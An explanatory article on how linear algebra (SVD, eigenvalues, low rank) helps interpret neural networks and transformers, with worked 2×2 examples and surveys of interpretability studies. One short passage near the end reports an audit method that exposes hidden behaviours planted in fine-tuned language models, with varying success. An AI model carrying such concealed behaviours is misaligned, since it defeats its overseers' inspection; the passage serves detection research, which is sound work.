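# Linear algebra and the understanding of neural networks: what it explains, where nonlinearity limits it, and whether alignment depends on it

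## Which parts of a neural network are linear?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, until the function can turn an image into the right label or a stretch of text into a good guess at the next word. Because engineers don't choose the weights individually, and a large language model has billions of them, a network can work well without anyone knowing in detail how. Nearly all of the weights are in matrices, and nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, is the obvious tool for studying what a trained network does. But the network also applies nonlinear functions between the multiplications. Linear algebra does not cover these functions, and the network would be of little use without them.

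How much linear algebra can explain about a network also matters for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, because many people working on it hope to inspect a network's internals directly. According to a remark attributed to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, anyone who has not solved alignment does not know enough linear algebra. Judging that claim requires some definitions, all of which can be illustrated with 2×2 examples.

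### Vectors, matrices and ways to take a matrix apart

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (1, 2), which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying M to (1, 2) means multiplying each row by the vector entry by entry and adding the products. The top row gives 3·1 + 0·2 = 3 and the bottom row gives 4·1 + 5·2 = 14, so M(1, 2) = (3, 14). The columns of M are its outputs for the two unit arrows, M(1, 0) = (3, 4) and M(0, 1) = (0, 5). The result (3, 14) is (3, 4) plus twice (0, 5).

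A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for all vectors x and y and every number c. Every matrix defines a linear map, and every linear map between lists of numbers can be written as a matrix. A basis is a set of vectors from which every other vector can be built in exactly one way by scaling and adding. If you know what a linear map does to each vector in a basis, you can work out what it does to any vector. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis of the plane, and so do (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the second basis, the vector (3, 1) is written as 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), so its coordinates become (2, 1), although the vector itself is unchanged.

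The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. M has rank 2. By contrast, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

sends (x, y) to (x + 2y)·(1, 2), so the whole plane lands on one line and the rank is 1. Such a matrix destroys information. It sends (2, −1) to zero, and no later step can recover how much of (2, −1) the input contained. A large matrix is low-rank if it has few output directions compared with its size.

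An eigenvector is a direction that a square matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. For M, the vector (0, 1) goes to (0, 5), which is 5 times itself, and (1, −2) goes to (3, −6), which is 3 times itself. In the basis of those two vectors M amounts to two separate multiplications, by 5 and by 3, and applying M ten times multiplies by 5¹⁰ and 3¹⁰. Eigenvalues can miss a good deal, though. The matrix

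$$N=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

takes the second coordinate, doubles it and puts it in the place of the first. Both of its eigenvalues are zero, although it plainly does something.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) has no such blind spot, and it exists for every matrix, square or not. It splits M into a sum of rank-1 terms:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

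The left-hand term reads how far the input extends along (1, 1) and writes the result along (1, 3). The other term reads along (1, −1) and writes along (3, −1). The two reading directions are perpendicular, and so are the two writing directions. When all four directions are scaled to length one, the strengths of the terms are the singular values, √45 ≈ 6.7 and √5 ≈ 2.2. These differ from the eigenvalues, which are 5 and 3. The decomposition of N has a single term, which reads along (0, 1), writes along (1, 0) and has strength 2. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains that keeping only the terms with the largest singular values gives the best approximation to a matrix at any chosen rank, under the usual measures of error. This is why people often plot a large matrix's spectrum, its full list of singular values (or of eigenvalues), to see how many of its directions matter.

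### One layer, and what stacking layers requires

The basic unit of a network is the layer,

$$h=\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where x is the input vector, W the weight matrix, b a vector of offsets (the bias), and σ an activation function that acts on each entry separately. The result h is the layer's vector of activations. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Strictly speaking Wx + b is affine and not linear, because the bias shifts everything by a constant. But one can append to x an extra entry that always equals 1 and move b into the matrix, so most people call the step linear anyway.

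Leave out σ, and a stack of layers does no more than one layer. Take

$$W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 1), W₁ gives (3, 1), and W₂ turns that into (3, 10). The product matrix W₂W₁ maps (1, 1) to (3, 10) in one step, and it matches applying W₁ and then W₂ on every other input. With biases, the two layers still reduce to one matrix and one offset, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). The same holds for any number of layers. Grosse concludes in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* that a deep linear network is no more powerful than a single linear layer.

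With ReLU between the two matrices, the input (1, −1) becomes (−1, −1) after W₁, ReLU turns that into (0, 0), and the output is (0, 0). The opposite input (−1, 1) becomes (1, 1) after W₁, passes through ReLU unchanged, and gives the output (1, 4). A linear map always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so no single matrix can replace this pair of layers. Still, the nonlinearity is mild. Gilbert Strang's textbook section *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* describes the graph of a ReLU network as a continuous surface of flat pieces that meet along folds. A network with three inputs and four ReLU neurons can have 15 pieces, and on each of them it is an affine map.

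What the folds buy shows up in the smallest example in the field. Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any affine function f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c satisfies

$$f(0,0)+f(1,1)=w_1+w_2+2c=f(0,1)+f(1,0).$$

Any affine function f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). XOR would need 0 + 0 on the left and 1 + 1 on the right, so no affine function computes it, and neither does any stack of layers without activation functions. A single layer also fails if f only has to be positive where XOR is 1 and zero or negative where XOR is 0, because the left side would be at most zero and the right side above zero. A single threshold unit can compute all 16 functions of two binary inputs except XOR and its negation. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to this limitation in 1969, and the textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* says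 it helped bring on the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest that lasted until about 1986.

One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. Grosse uses one hidden unit that detects whether at least one input is on and another that detects whether both are. A version with ReLU is

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

With both inputs off, the hidden activations are (0, 0) and y = 0. With one input on, they are (1, 0) and y = 1, and with both on, they are (2, 1) and y = 0.

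Without ReLU, the same weights give y = 2 − a − b, which matches XOR on three of the four inputs. ReLU corrects the fourth, a = b = 0, by changing a single −1 to 0. This effect can't be seen from the weight matrices alone. The hidden layer's weight matrix has 1 in all four places and therefore rank 1, which suggests a layer that only adds its inputs. Changing the bias from −1 to −2, with both matrices unchanged, does make the network compute a + b on these four inputs.

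### The transformer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. A series of blocks then adds to these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, whose heads move information between tokens' vectors, and an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Finally, a matrix turns the last token's vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents this computation in a way that makes its linear parts easy to see, and the formulas below mostly follow it. In these formulas, i and j are token positions.

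| Step | Computation | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $x_i=W_E t_i$ | Yes |
| Normalisation | subtract the mean, divide by the size, rescale | All except the division |
| Query-key scores | $s_{ij}=x_i^{T}W_Q^{T}W_K x_j$ | In $x_i$ and in $x_j$ separately, not in both together |
| Softmax | $A_{ij}=e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$ | No |
| Value matrix | $v_j=W_V x_j$ | Yes |
| Mixing across tokens | $r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ | Only while $A$ stays fixed |
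| Output matrix | $W_O r_i$ | Yes |
| MLP layer | $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x_i)$ | The two matrices are, $\sigma$ is not |
| Addition to the residual stream | $x_i$ + the layer's output | Yes |
| Unembedding (logits) | $W_U x_i$ | Yes |

The embedding counts as linear because each token enters as a vector $t_i$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying it by $W_E$ selects the matching column of $W_E$.

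The query-key scores determine how strongly token i draws on token j. They are bilinear, meaning that each score is a linear function of either vector when the other is held fixed. Doubling the whole residual stream therefore quadruples every score. Softmax then converts the scores for token i into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0 and 1.1 become weights of about 1/4 and 3/4, while doubling them to 0 and 2.2 gives about 1/10 and 9/10. Softmax thus exaggerates differences between scores, and a higher score for one token lowers the weights of the others.

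Normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable size. Elhage and colleagues point out that almost all of it can be treated as linear, because subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map and the learned rescaling can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step divides each token's vector by a number that depends on that vector, so x and 2x give the same output, whereas a linear map would double its output.

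The MLP layer is the hard part to treat linearly. It can be written as a sum over neurons, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, applies σ, and adds that multiple of an output direction to the stream. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* notes the resemblance to an SVD, where each term also maps one input direction to one output direction. But the SVD has no σ, and its directions are perpendicular. An MLP layer's directions can't all be perpendicular, because it typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

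Every layer reads from the residual stream through a matrix and adds to it through a matrix, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The choice of basis for the stream is therefore arbitrary, and its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Coordinates inside the MLP layer may have special meaning, because σ acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

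This description still largely applies to current models. Sebastian Raschka's survey *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds recent models structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) trains models of a typical current design, with normalisation that omits mean subtraction, attention with rotary position encoding, residual additions and a gated MLP layer. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so it is linear at any given position. The gate adds a nonlinearity because the layer multiplies σ(W₁x) entry by entry with W₂x, and both factors depend on the input x, as the equations in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) show. In mixture-of-experts models, the input also determines which weight matrices are used. In Laguna XS.2, for example, a router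 picks 8 of 256 small MLP layers for each token, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Attention with the pattern held fixed

The attention layer looks thoroughly nonlinear, yet most of it turns linear after a single simplification. Put the last steps of a head together and its output at token i is

$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}W_V x_j=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j.$$

The output in this formula depends on the vectors $x_j$ in two ways, directly through the terms on the right and indirectly through the weights $A_{ij}$. If the weights stay constant, only the direct dependence remains, and the head applies one matrix, $W_OW_V$, to each token's vector and outputs a weighted sum of the results. This matrix is called the head's OV matrix. Suppose it were the matrix M from above, with two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and attention weights 1/4 and 3/4. The head would output 1/4·(3,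 4) + 3/4·(0, 5) = (0.75, 4.75), and doubling both vectors with the weights fixed would double the output. Because $W_V$ compresses each token's vector into a much smaller one before $W_O$ expands it again, an OV matrix always has low rank. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues mostly used, it is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64.

They describe the simplification as running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern. The second run uses the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones, and in a model that has only attention layers the logits are then a linear function of the tokens (setting normalisation aside). With one attention layer the whole model becomes

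$$\text{logits}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_{h}\sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\,W_UW^{h}_OW^{h}_VW_E\,t_j,$$

where h runs over the heads. The term $W_UW_E$ depends only on the present token and can store facts about adjacent pairs, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each head adds the effect of the earlier tokens it attends to. This is exact algebra for the recorded patterns, with no approximation in it. But these were toy models of at most two layers, and in an ordinary transformer the activation function in the MLP layers blocks the same move.

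Researchers now use the same technique on much larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors so that a model's features would interact linearly on a given prompt. Freezing was not enough for the MLP layers, so they trained a more interpretable substitute. Their obstacles to linearity (attention patterns, normalisation and MLP layers) are the same as those in the table.

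An analysis with frozen attention patterns shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, continues with "Sally". An analysis with frozen attention traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains almost nothing, because the interesting question is how the model picked out that token. Answering it required going back to the bilinear attention scores. Even then, a position's score alone doesn't determine how much attention it gets, because softmax makes that depend on the scores of all the other positions too.

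The linearity of the path through the value and output matrices is also a design choice, and some models drop it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, note that these two matrices merge into one low-rank linear map, which they treat as a weakness. They inserted a gate between them, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token and multiplies into the head's result. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.953, so size alone does not explain the gain. They attribute it partly to the added nonlinearity and partly to the many gate values near zero. *GatedV* (2026) applies a nonlinear function directly to the value vectors. In models like these,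 no fixed OV matrix describes a head, although freezing the gate values along with the attention pattern would still give a linear map for that one input.

### Three meanings of "linear"

So far "linear" has meant linear in the input, so that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. People who call neural networks linear often mean one of two other things.

A model can be linear in its weights without being linear in its input, and vice versa. Grosse's example of the first is a cubic curve, y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³. Doubling all four weights doubles y for any x, but doubling x generally does not. The two-layer network y = w₂w₁x is linear in x, but doubling both weights quadruples y. Real networks are linear in neither their weights nor their input, though some very wide ones stay close to a linear function of their weights during training, which makes that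 training much easier to analyse.

The remaining meaning of "linear" concerns how a network represents concepts. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The claim is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations extend in that direction. The directions need not be perpendicular, and with superposition there can be more features than dimensions. The claim describes the vectors inside the network, but not how the network computes them.

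The XOR network is linear in some of these senses but not in others. The sum of the four values proves that it is not linear in its input. It is linear in its two output weights when the hidden layer is fixed, but not in all of its weights together. It also represents its answer as a direction, because measuring the hidden activations along (1, −2) shows whether exactly one input is on. No direction in the input space does this, so the network needs a nonlinear step to produce this linear representation.

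So finding a direction for French inside a language model is not evidence that the model's computation is close to linear, and a theorem about models that are linear in their weights doesn't show whether concepts are directions. What linear algebra explains depends on which meaning of "linear" is being used.

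## What can be read from a single weight matrix?

A weight matrix acts linearly on every input and stays the same whatever text the model receives, so an analyst can study it without running the model. Its individual entries are hard to interpret, however. Since 2022, several groups have looked for directions in single matrices that people can interpret, mostly using the SVD and mostly in small models.

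### From a singular vector to a list of words

In a real model, each direction that the SVD finds is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can translate a writing direction from an OV matrix into words with the model's last step, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This is possible because the OV matrix writes into the same residual stream that $W_U$ reads. We multiply the direction by $W_U$ as if it were the model's final vector, sort the vocabulary by score and look at the top ten or twenty words.

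The stronger term of the matrix M from earlier writes along (1, 3), and the weaker term writes along (3, −1). Suppose M is the OV matrix of a model with a two-dimensional stream and a four-word vocabulary, where the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 2) for "fire", (0, 2) for "flame", (2, −1) for "the" and (−1, −2) for "ice". The dot products of these rows with (1, 3) are 7, 6, −1 and −7, so "fire" and "flame" rank highest and "ice" ranks lowest. The dot products with (3, −1) are 1, −2, 7 and −1, so "the" ranks highest.

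Every singular vector has two such lists, one for the vector and one for its negative, because flipping the signs of the reading and writing directions together leaves the term unchanged. M's stronger term pushes towards "fire" when the input extends along (1, 1) and towards "ice" when it extends along (−1, −1). The method also works for the two matrices of an MLP layer if one uses the directions that connect to the residual stream, which are the reading directions of the input matrix and the writing directions of the output matrix.

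Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, had already projected weights onto the vocabulary, though without using singular vectors, and they stated the method's assumptions. It ignores normalisation and biases, and it needs a linear map from the final vector to the vocabulary. GPT-2 has one, but models such as BERT use a small nonlinear network there. A bigger assumption is that a direction means the same in an early block as at the output. This is plausible because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays in the sum. But the outputs of later blocks also depend on that direction, and the word list leaves out this effect.

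### The first word lists from GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 models in 2022. They had found that most individual neurons gave lists without a theme, but singular vectors did much better. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks of 16 heads each, one head in block 22 produced separate lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a singular vector with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. A head's first singular vector usually gave only very common words. Random matrices, which they tried as a control, gave no themes. In the later blocks, they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors interpretable.

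That percentage is rough because it depends on human judgement. For the MLP input matrices, they went through 960 directions by hand in about six hours and accepted a list if roughly 70–80% of its words shared a theme. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check the answers. With both methods, later blocks had more readable lists. In the hand labelling, singular vectors in the middle of the ranking were the most readable, but GPT-3's labels showed little difference along the ranking. GPT-3 also tended to assign themes to meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The percentage also counts only whether lists make sense to a reader, and the model may not use the directions they come from.

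Millidge and Black also began to test that. They deleted singular directions from a matrix by subtracting their rank-1 terms. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction from one head lowered the probability of "fire" more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's behavior, apparently because many layers do similar work.

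They had no success with query-key matrices, and guessed that attention often matches tokens by grammar or position, which would produce meaningless word lists. They also warned against concluding too much from the successes. They thought linear features were probably the easy part, and that even a complete account of them would leave out much of what the network does.

### When the SVD has no unique answer

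John Wentworth raised a mathematical objection in the discussion of their results. If two singular values are equal, the SVD does not determine the corresponding singular vectors. The smallest example is the 2×2 identity matrix, which one can split in either of these ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

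The first split uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second uses (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are correct SVDs with two singular values of 1, as is a split along any other pair of perpendicular directions. If (1, 0) represented fire and (0, 1) represented law, the SVD could return two directions that each mix fire with law.

Exact ties hardly ever happen in trained weights, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. Compare

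$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of the two matrices differ by at most 0.01, but the singular directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the left-hand matrix and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the right-hand one, a turn of 45 degrees. If the singular values were 3 and 1, the same off-diagonal entries would turn the directions by only about 0.3 degrees. So when several singular values are close together, a little noise mixes their singular vectors, and only the space those vectors span together is reliable.

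Wentworth was looking at a plot in which nearly all singular values of an OV matrix seemed to be about 10 or about 0. Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because the matrix has rank 64, and the sudden drop to almost zero after the 64th value had compressed the scale for the other values. Replotted without the drop, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

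Judging by that plot, this answers the objection, but perhaps not completely. If the values do start near 10, neighbours differ by only 4 or 5% on average. Whether that is enough to prevent mixing depends on how noisy trained weights are, which neither of them measured. Mixing could also go unnoticed, because the lists from one head often share a broad theme, so a mixture of a newspaper direction and a social media direction would still look coherent.

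Better evidence came from query-key matrices, of all places. Write Ω for $W_Q^TW_K$. A head's score for a pair of tokens then splits into singular terms,

$$x_i^{T}\,\Omega\,x_j=\sum_k (u_k\cdot x_i)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j),$$

and each term is large only if token i contains the direction $u_k$ and token j contains $v_k$. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when these directions coincide with features. They trained a toy model in which they could see the features, and rewarded its head for attending wherever one particular feature met another. The head's top singular vectors lined up with those two features. With 20 such pairs, all 20 lined up. They also proved that for a single pair the match is exact if the features spread evenly over the space, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. In the run with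 20 pairs, each pair had a different target strength, which keeps the singular values apart, so this run did not include the ties that Wentworth had in mind.

Nobody knows the features of a real language model in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and only a few features matter for a given pair of tokens, then a few of a head's 64 terms should account for its attention for that pair. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough in the heads they examined, and the terms with the smallest singular values often contributed most. The pattern emerged during training. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so low rank alone does not explain it.

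Arbitrary mixtures would spread each score over many terms, so this result is evidence against heavy mixing in these heads. It also suggests that Millidge and Black found nothing in query-key matrices because a direction can affect a head's scores without corresponding to any set of words.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Some attention heads copy tokens, so when they attend to "Sally", they raise the score of "Sally" as the next word. Eigenvectors suit the study of copying better than singular vectors do, because a matrix maps each of its eigenvectors to a multiple of itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied out the whole path from an attended token to the logits, $W_UW_OW_VW_E$. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and its eigenvalues are one way to summarise them.

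A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. An eigenvector normally has both positive and negative entries, so it can be read as two groups, such as singular and plural words, where attending to a word from either group raises the scores of its own group and lowers those of the other. In a random matrix, about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive, and many are complex numbers. In the one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and inspecting the entries directly also suggested copying.

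They were careful to call such heads copying only "on average". The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and here each diagonal entry is the effect of one token on its own score. A positive sum still leaves room for exceptions. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A, the vector (1, 0), gives (−1, 2), which lowers A's score and raises B's. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart. A equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1). The matrix leaves (3, −2) unchanged and doubles (1, −1), so the first coordinate goes from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 4 = −1. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular and the eigenvalues positive, attending to a token could not lower that token's score.

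A common copying score divides the sum of the eigenvalues' real parts by the sum of their absolute values. The matrix above scores a perfect 1. *An Induction Head in Disguise* applies the score to a small model trained on Nietzsche one character at a time. One of the model's 24 heads scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. The top head copied quotation marks most strongly, which suggested that it closed quotations. But on test sentences, it attended to the character that had followed the previous occurrence of the current character. That makes it an induction head, a common type of head that continues repeated sequences.

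The same head's OV matrix also seemed to contain a rule for brackets, since attending to "(" raised the score of ")". But the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not it was still open, so the model couldn't properly use the rule. The test used only a few handwritten sentences, but the limit is the same as in the "Aunt Sally" example, because the OV matrix does not determine where the head attends.

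The signs of eigenvalues can also mislead in query-key matrices. These matrices are usually not symmetric, so some researchers study their symmetric part, the average of the matrix and its mirror image across the diagonal. One of them found that about half of the 64 largest eigenvalues of a GPT-2 head were negative and suggested that this made the head suppress itself. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head. The earlier matrix N, whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the top right corner, is a small example. Its symmetric part has 1 in both off-diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. O'Desky proved that the same balance follows from the way attention heads multiply queries by keys, for almost any choice of weights. The even split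 of signs therefore doesn't reflect anything the model learned, though the sizes of the eigenvalues may. The copying test is safer in this respect because a head's construction doesn't force most OV eigenvalues to be positive.

### Does the model use what the list describes?

A direction's word list can be tested as a prediction. If the list begins with "fire", adding that direction to the residual stream should make fire words more likely. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) added directions to the residual stream of Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and compared the change in the model's logits with the scores behind the word list. For MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was near zero in the first six layers (about −0.03 to 0.07), then rose unevenly to about 0.91 in the last layer. For attention output matrices, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.53 in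 the early layers and reached 0.75 in the last.

A word list from an early layer can be a very poor guide to what the direction does, because many later layers respond to that direction before the output. This may also partly explain why Millidge and Black found fewer readable lists in early blocks.

Manvi and Tajreen took their directions from SVDs of slices of each matrix, because the SVD of the whole matrix did badly on another measure. They computed how much of what a layer writes on real text lies along a given direction, beyond what one would expect from a random direction. In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, the average was 1.5% for singular vectors of the whole matrix and 12.2% for those of slices. An SVD ranks directions by how much the matrix can stretch an input of length one, with no regard to which inputs occur. If a model only ever fed M vectors along (1, −1), M's stronger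 term would contribute nothing. (All 182 matrices in the study passed its overall set of checks, but a correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test, so the correlations themselves are more informative.)

Finding out which directions matter requires running the model. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split every head's query-key and OV matrices in GPT-2 small, and both matrices of every MLP layer, into singular directions, and gave each direction a coefficient between 0 and 1. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the coefficients to preserve the model's predictions while reducing as many of them as possible. When the coefficient of an OV or MLP direction was 0, the direction carried the signal from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, so that later layers still received normal-looking inputs.

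| Task | Example | Directions turned off | Accuracy, reduced / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | A sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to" → Mary | 91.3% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | "So David is a really great friend, isn't" → he | 96.8% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater than | "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" → 28 | 95.2% | not given | 0.33 |

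Pruning had almost no effect on performance in the pronoun task but noticeably reduced it in the indirect object task. The low match in the last row is hard to interpret because any later year is a correct answer. The directions kept after pruning reproduced the model's behaviour better than an equal number of directions with the largest singular values did.

A direction with a readable word list may not help the model with its task. In the pronoun task, the top singular vector of head 7 in layer 11 has the words "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She", and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other gender-related direction that Ahmad and colleagues list. Judging by the weights alone, it would seem to be the model's main direction for female pronouns. But its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it doesn't help the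 model choose between "he" and "she", and its dial went to almost zero. The top direction of head 9 in layer 10 has a similar word list and a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation averaged −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and its dial stayed at 1.

Ahmad and colleagues then intervened on the directions that had survived, replacing each gender direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5% of the model's "he" answers into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers into "he". To reverse all the answers in both cases, they had to multiply the singular values by five. The directions therefore have a causal effect, but at their natural strength they account for only part of the model's choice. The experiment also added the changes directly to the final residual stream, so it did not measure any effects through later layers.

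Ahmad and colleagues also used the dials to examine a single head. Head 6 in layer 9 is a known "name mover", which copies names to the end of the sentence. One of its query-key directions separates names from verbs, another responds to people, most strongly at their first mention, and the top one responds almost only to the first token of the text. The researchers found these roles by observing the directions on prompts rather than projecting them onto the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's real subroutines, and that analysing each matrix separately can miss effects that arise when components interact.

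### MLP layers and image models

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the same treatment to MLP matrices, dividing them into "detector-effector units". In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the matrix outputs the vector paired with it. They also measure how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction. In GPT-2 models, their method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into features.

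The speed is an advantage, but no singular term of either matrix describes the whole step from the residual stream to the hidden neurons and back. A term from the input matrix covers only the path from the stream to the neurons, and a term from the output matrix covers only the path back. Between the two matrices, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it can spread the signal from one input direction over many output directions.

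OV matrices have no such gap, and they have given some of the clearest readings, both in language models and elsewhere. CLIP models place images and captions in a shared vector space, so researchers can compare a direction in the image network with the vectors of short phrases. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has 64 singular directions.

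They found that the usual approach of listing the nearest phrases can mislead. A direction for "a red apple" might be labelled only "apple" or "red" if the phrase list lacks the combination. They therefore wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. One sum contained "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another contained "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The phrases in each sum are similar partly because the method's selection rule favours phrases that resemble those already chosen.

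The edits are stronger evidence because they test how the directions affect the model's behaviour. Gentile and colleagues raised or lowered individual singular values, without any training, and this made the model less sensitive to misleading cues in images and improved its classification. They also found that fine-tuning CLIP for a new task mostly changed the strengths of existing directions and added few new ones.

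An SVD of the change in weights can itself serve as an audit. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* kept only the strongest term of each weight change in language models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours. This exposed the behaviour in 85–98% of cases for one kind of fine-tuning but only 18–38% for another.

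## Is what a network learns low rank?

An audit can expose a hidden behaviour from the strongest singular term of a weight change only if fine-tuning has packed that behaviour into very few directions. Many researchers suspect that learning in general works like this, and they describe what a network learns as low rank. But they apply the phrase to four different things: the trained weight matrix, the change that fine-tuning makes to it, the activations, and the set of weights found across many trained models. Any of these can be low rank while the others are not. Take

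$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting matrix has rank 2, the change has rank 1, and the resulting matrix has rank 2. If the resulting matrix receives only multiples of (1, 0) as inputs, all its outputs are multiples of (2, 2), so the activations span one dimension even though the matrix has rank 2. A hundred models that all started from the identity matrix would resemble one another even if their changes had nothing in common.

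Almost every weight matrix in a real network has full rank in the exact sense, although products such as the OV matrix are an exception. The practical question is how many singular terms one can delete before the network performs worse, and the answer depends on how one measures performance.

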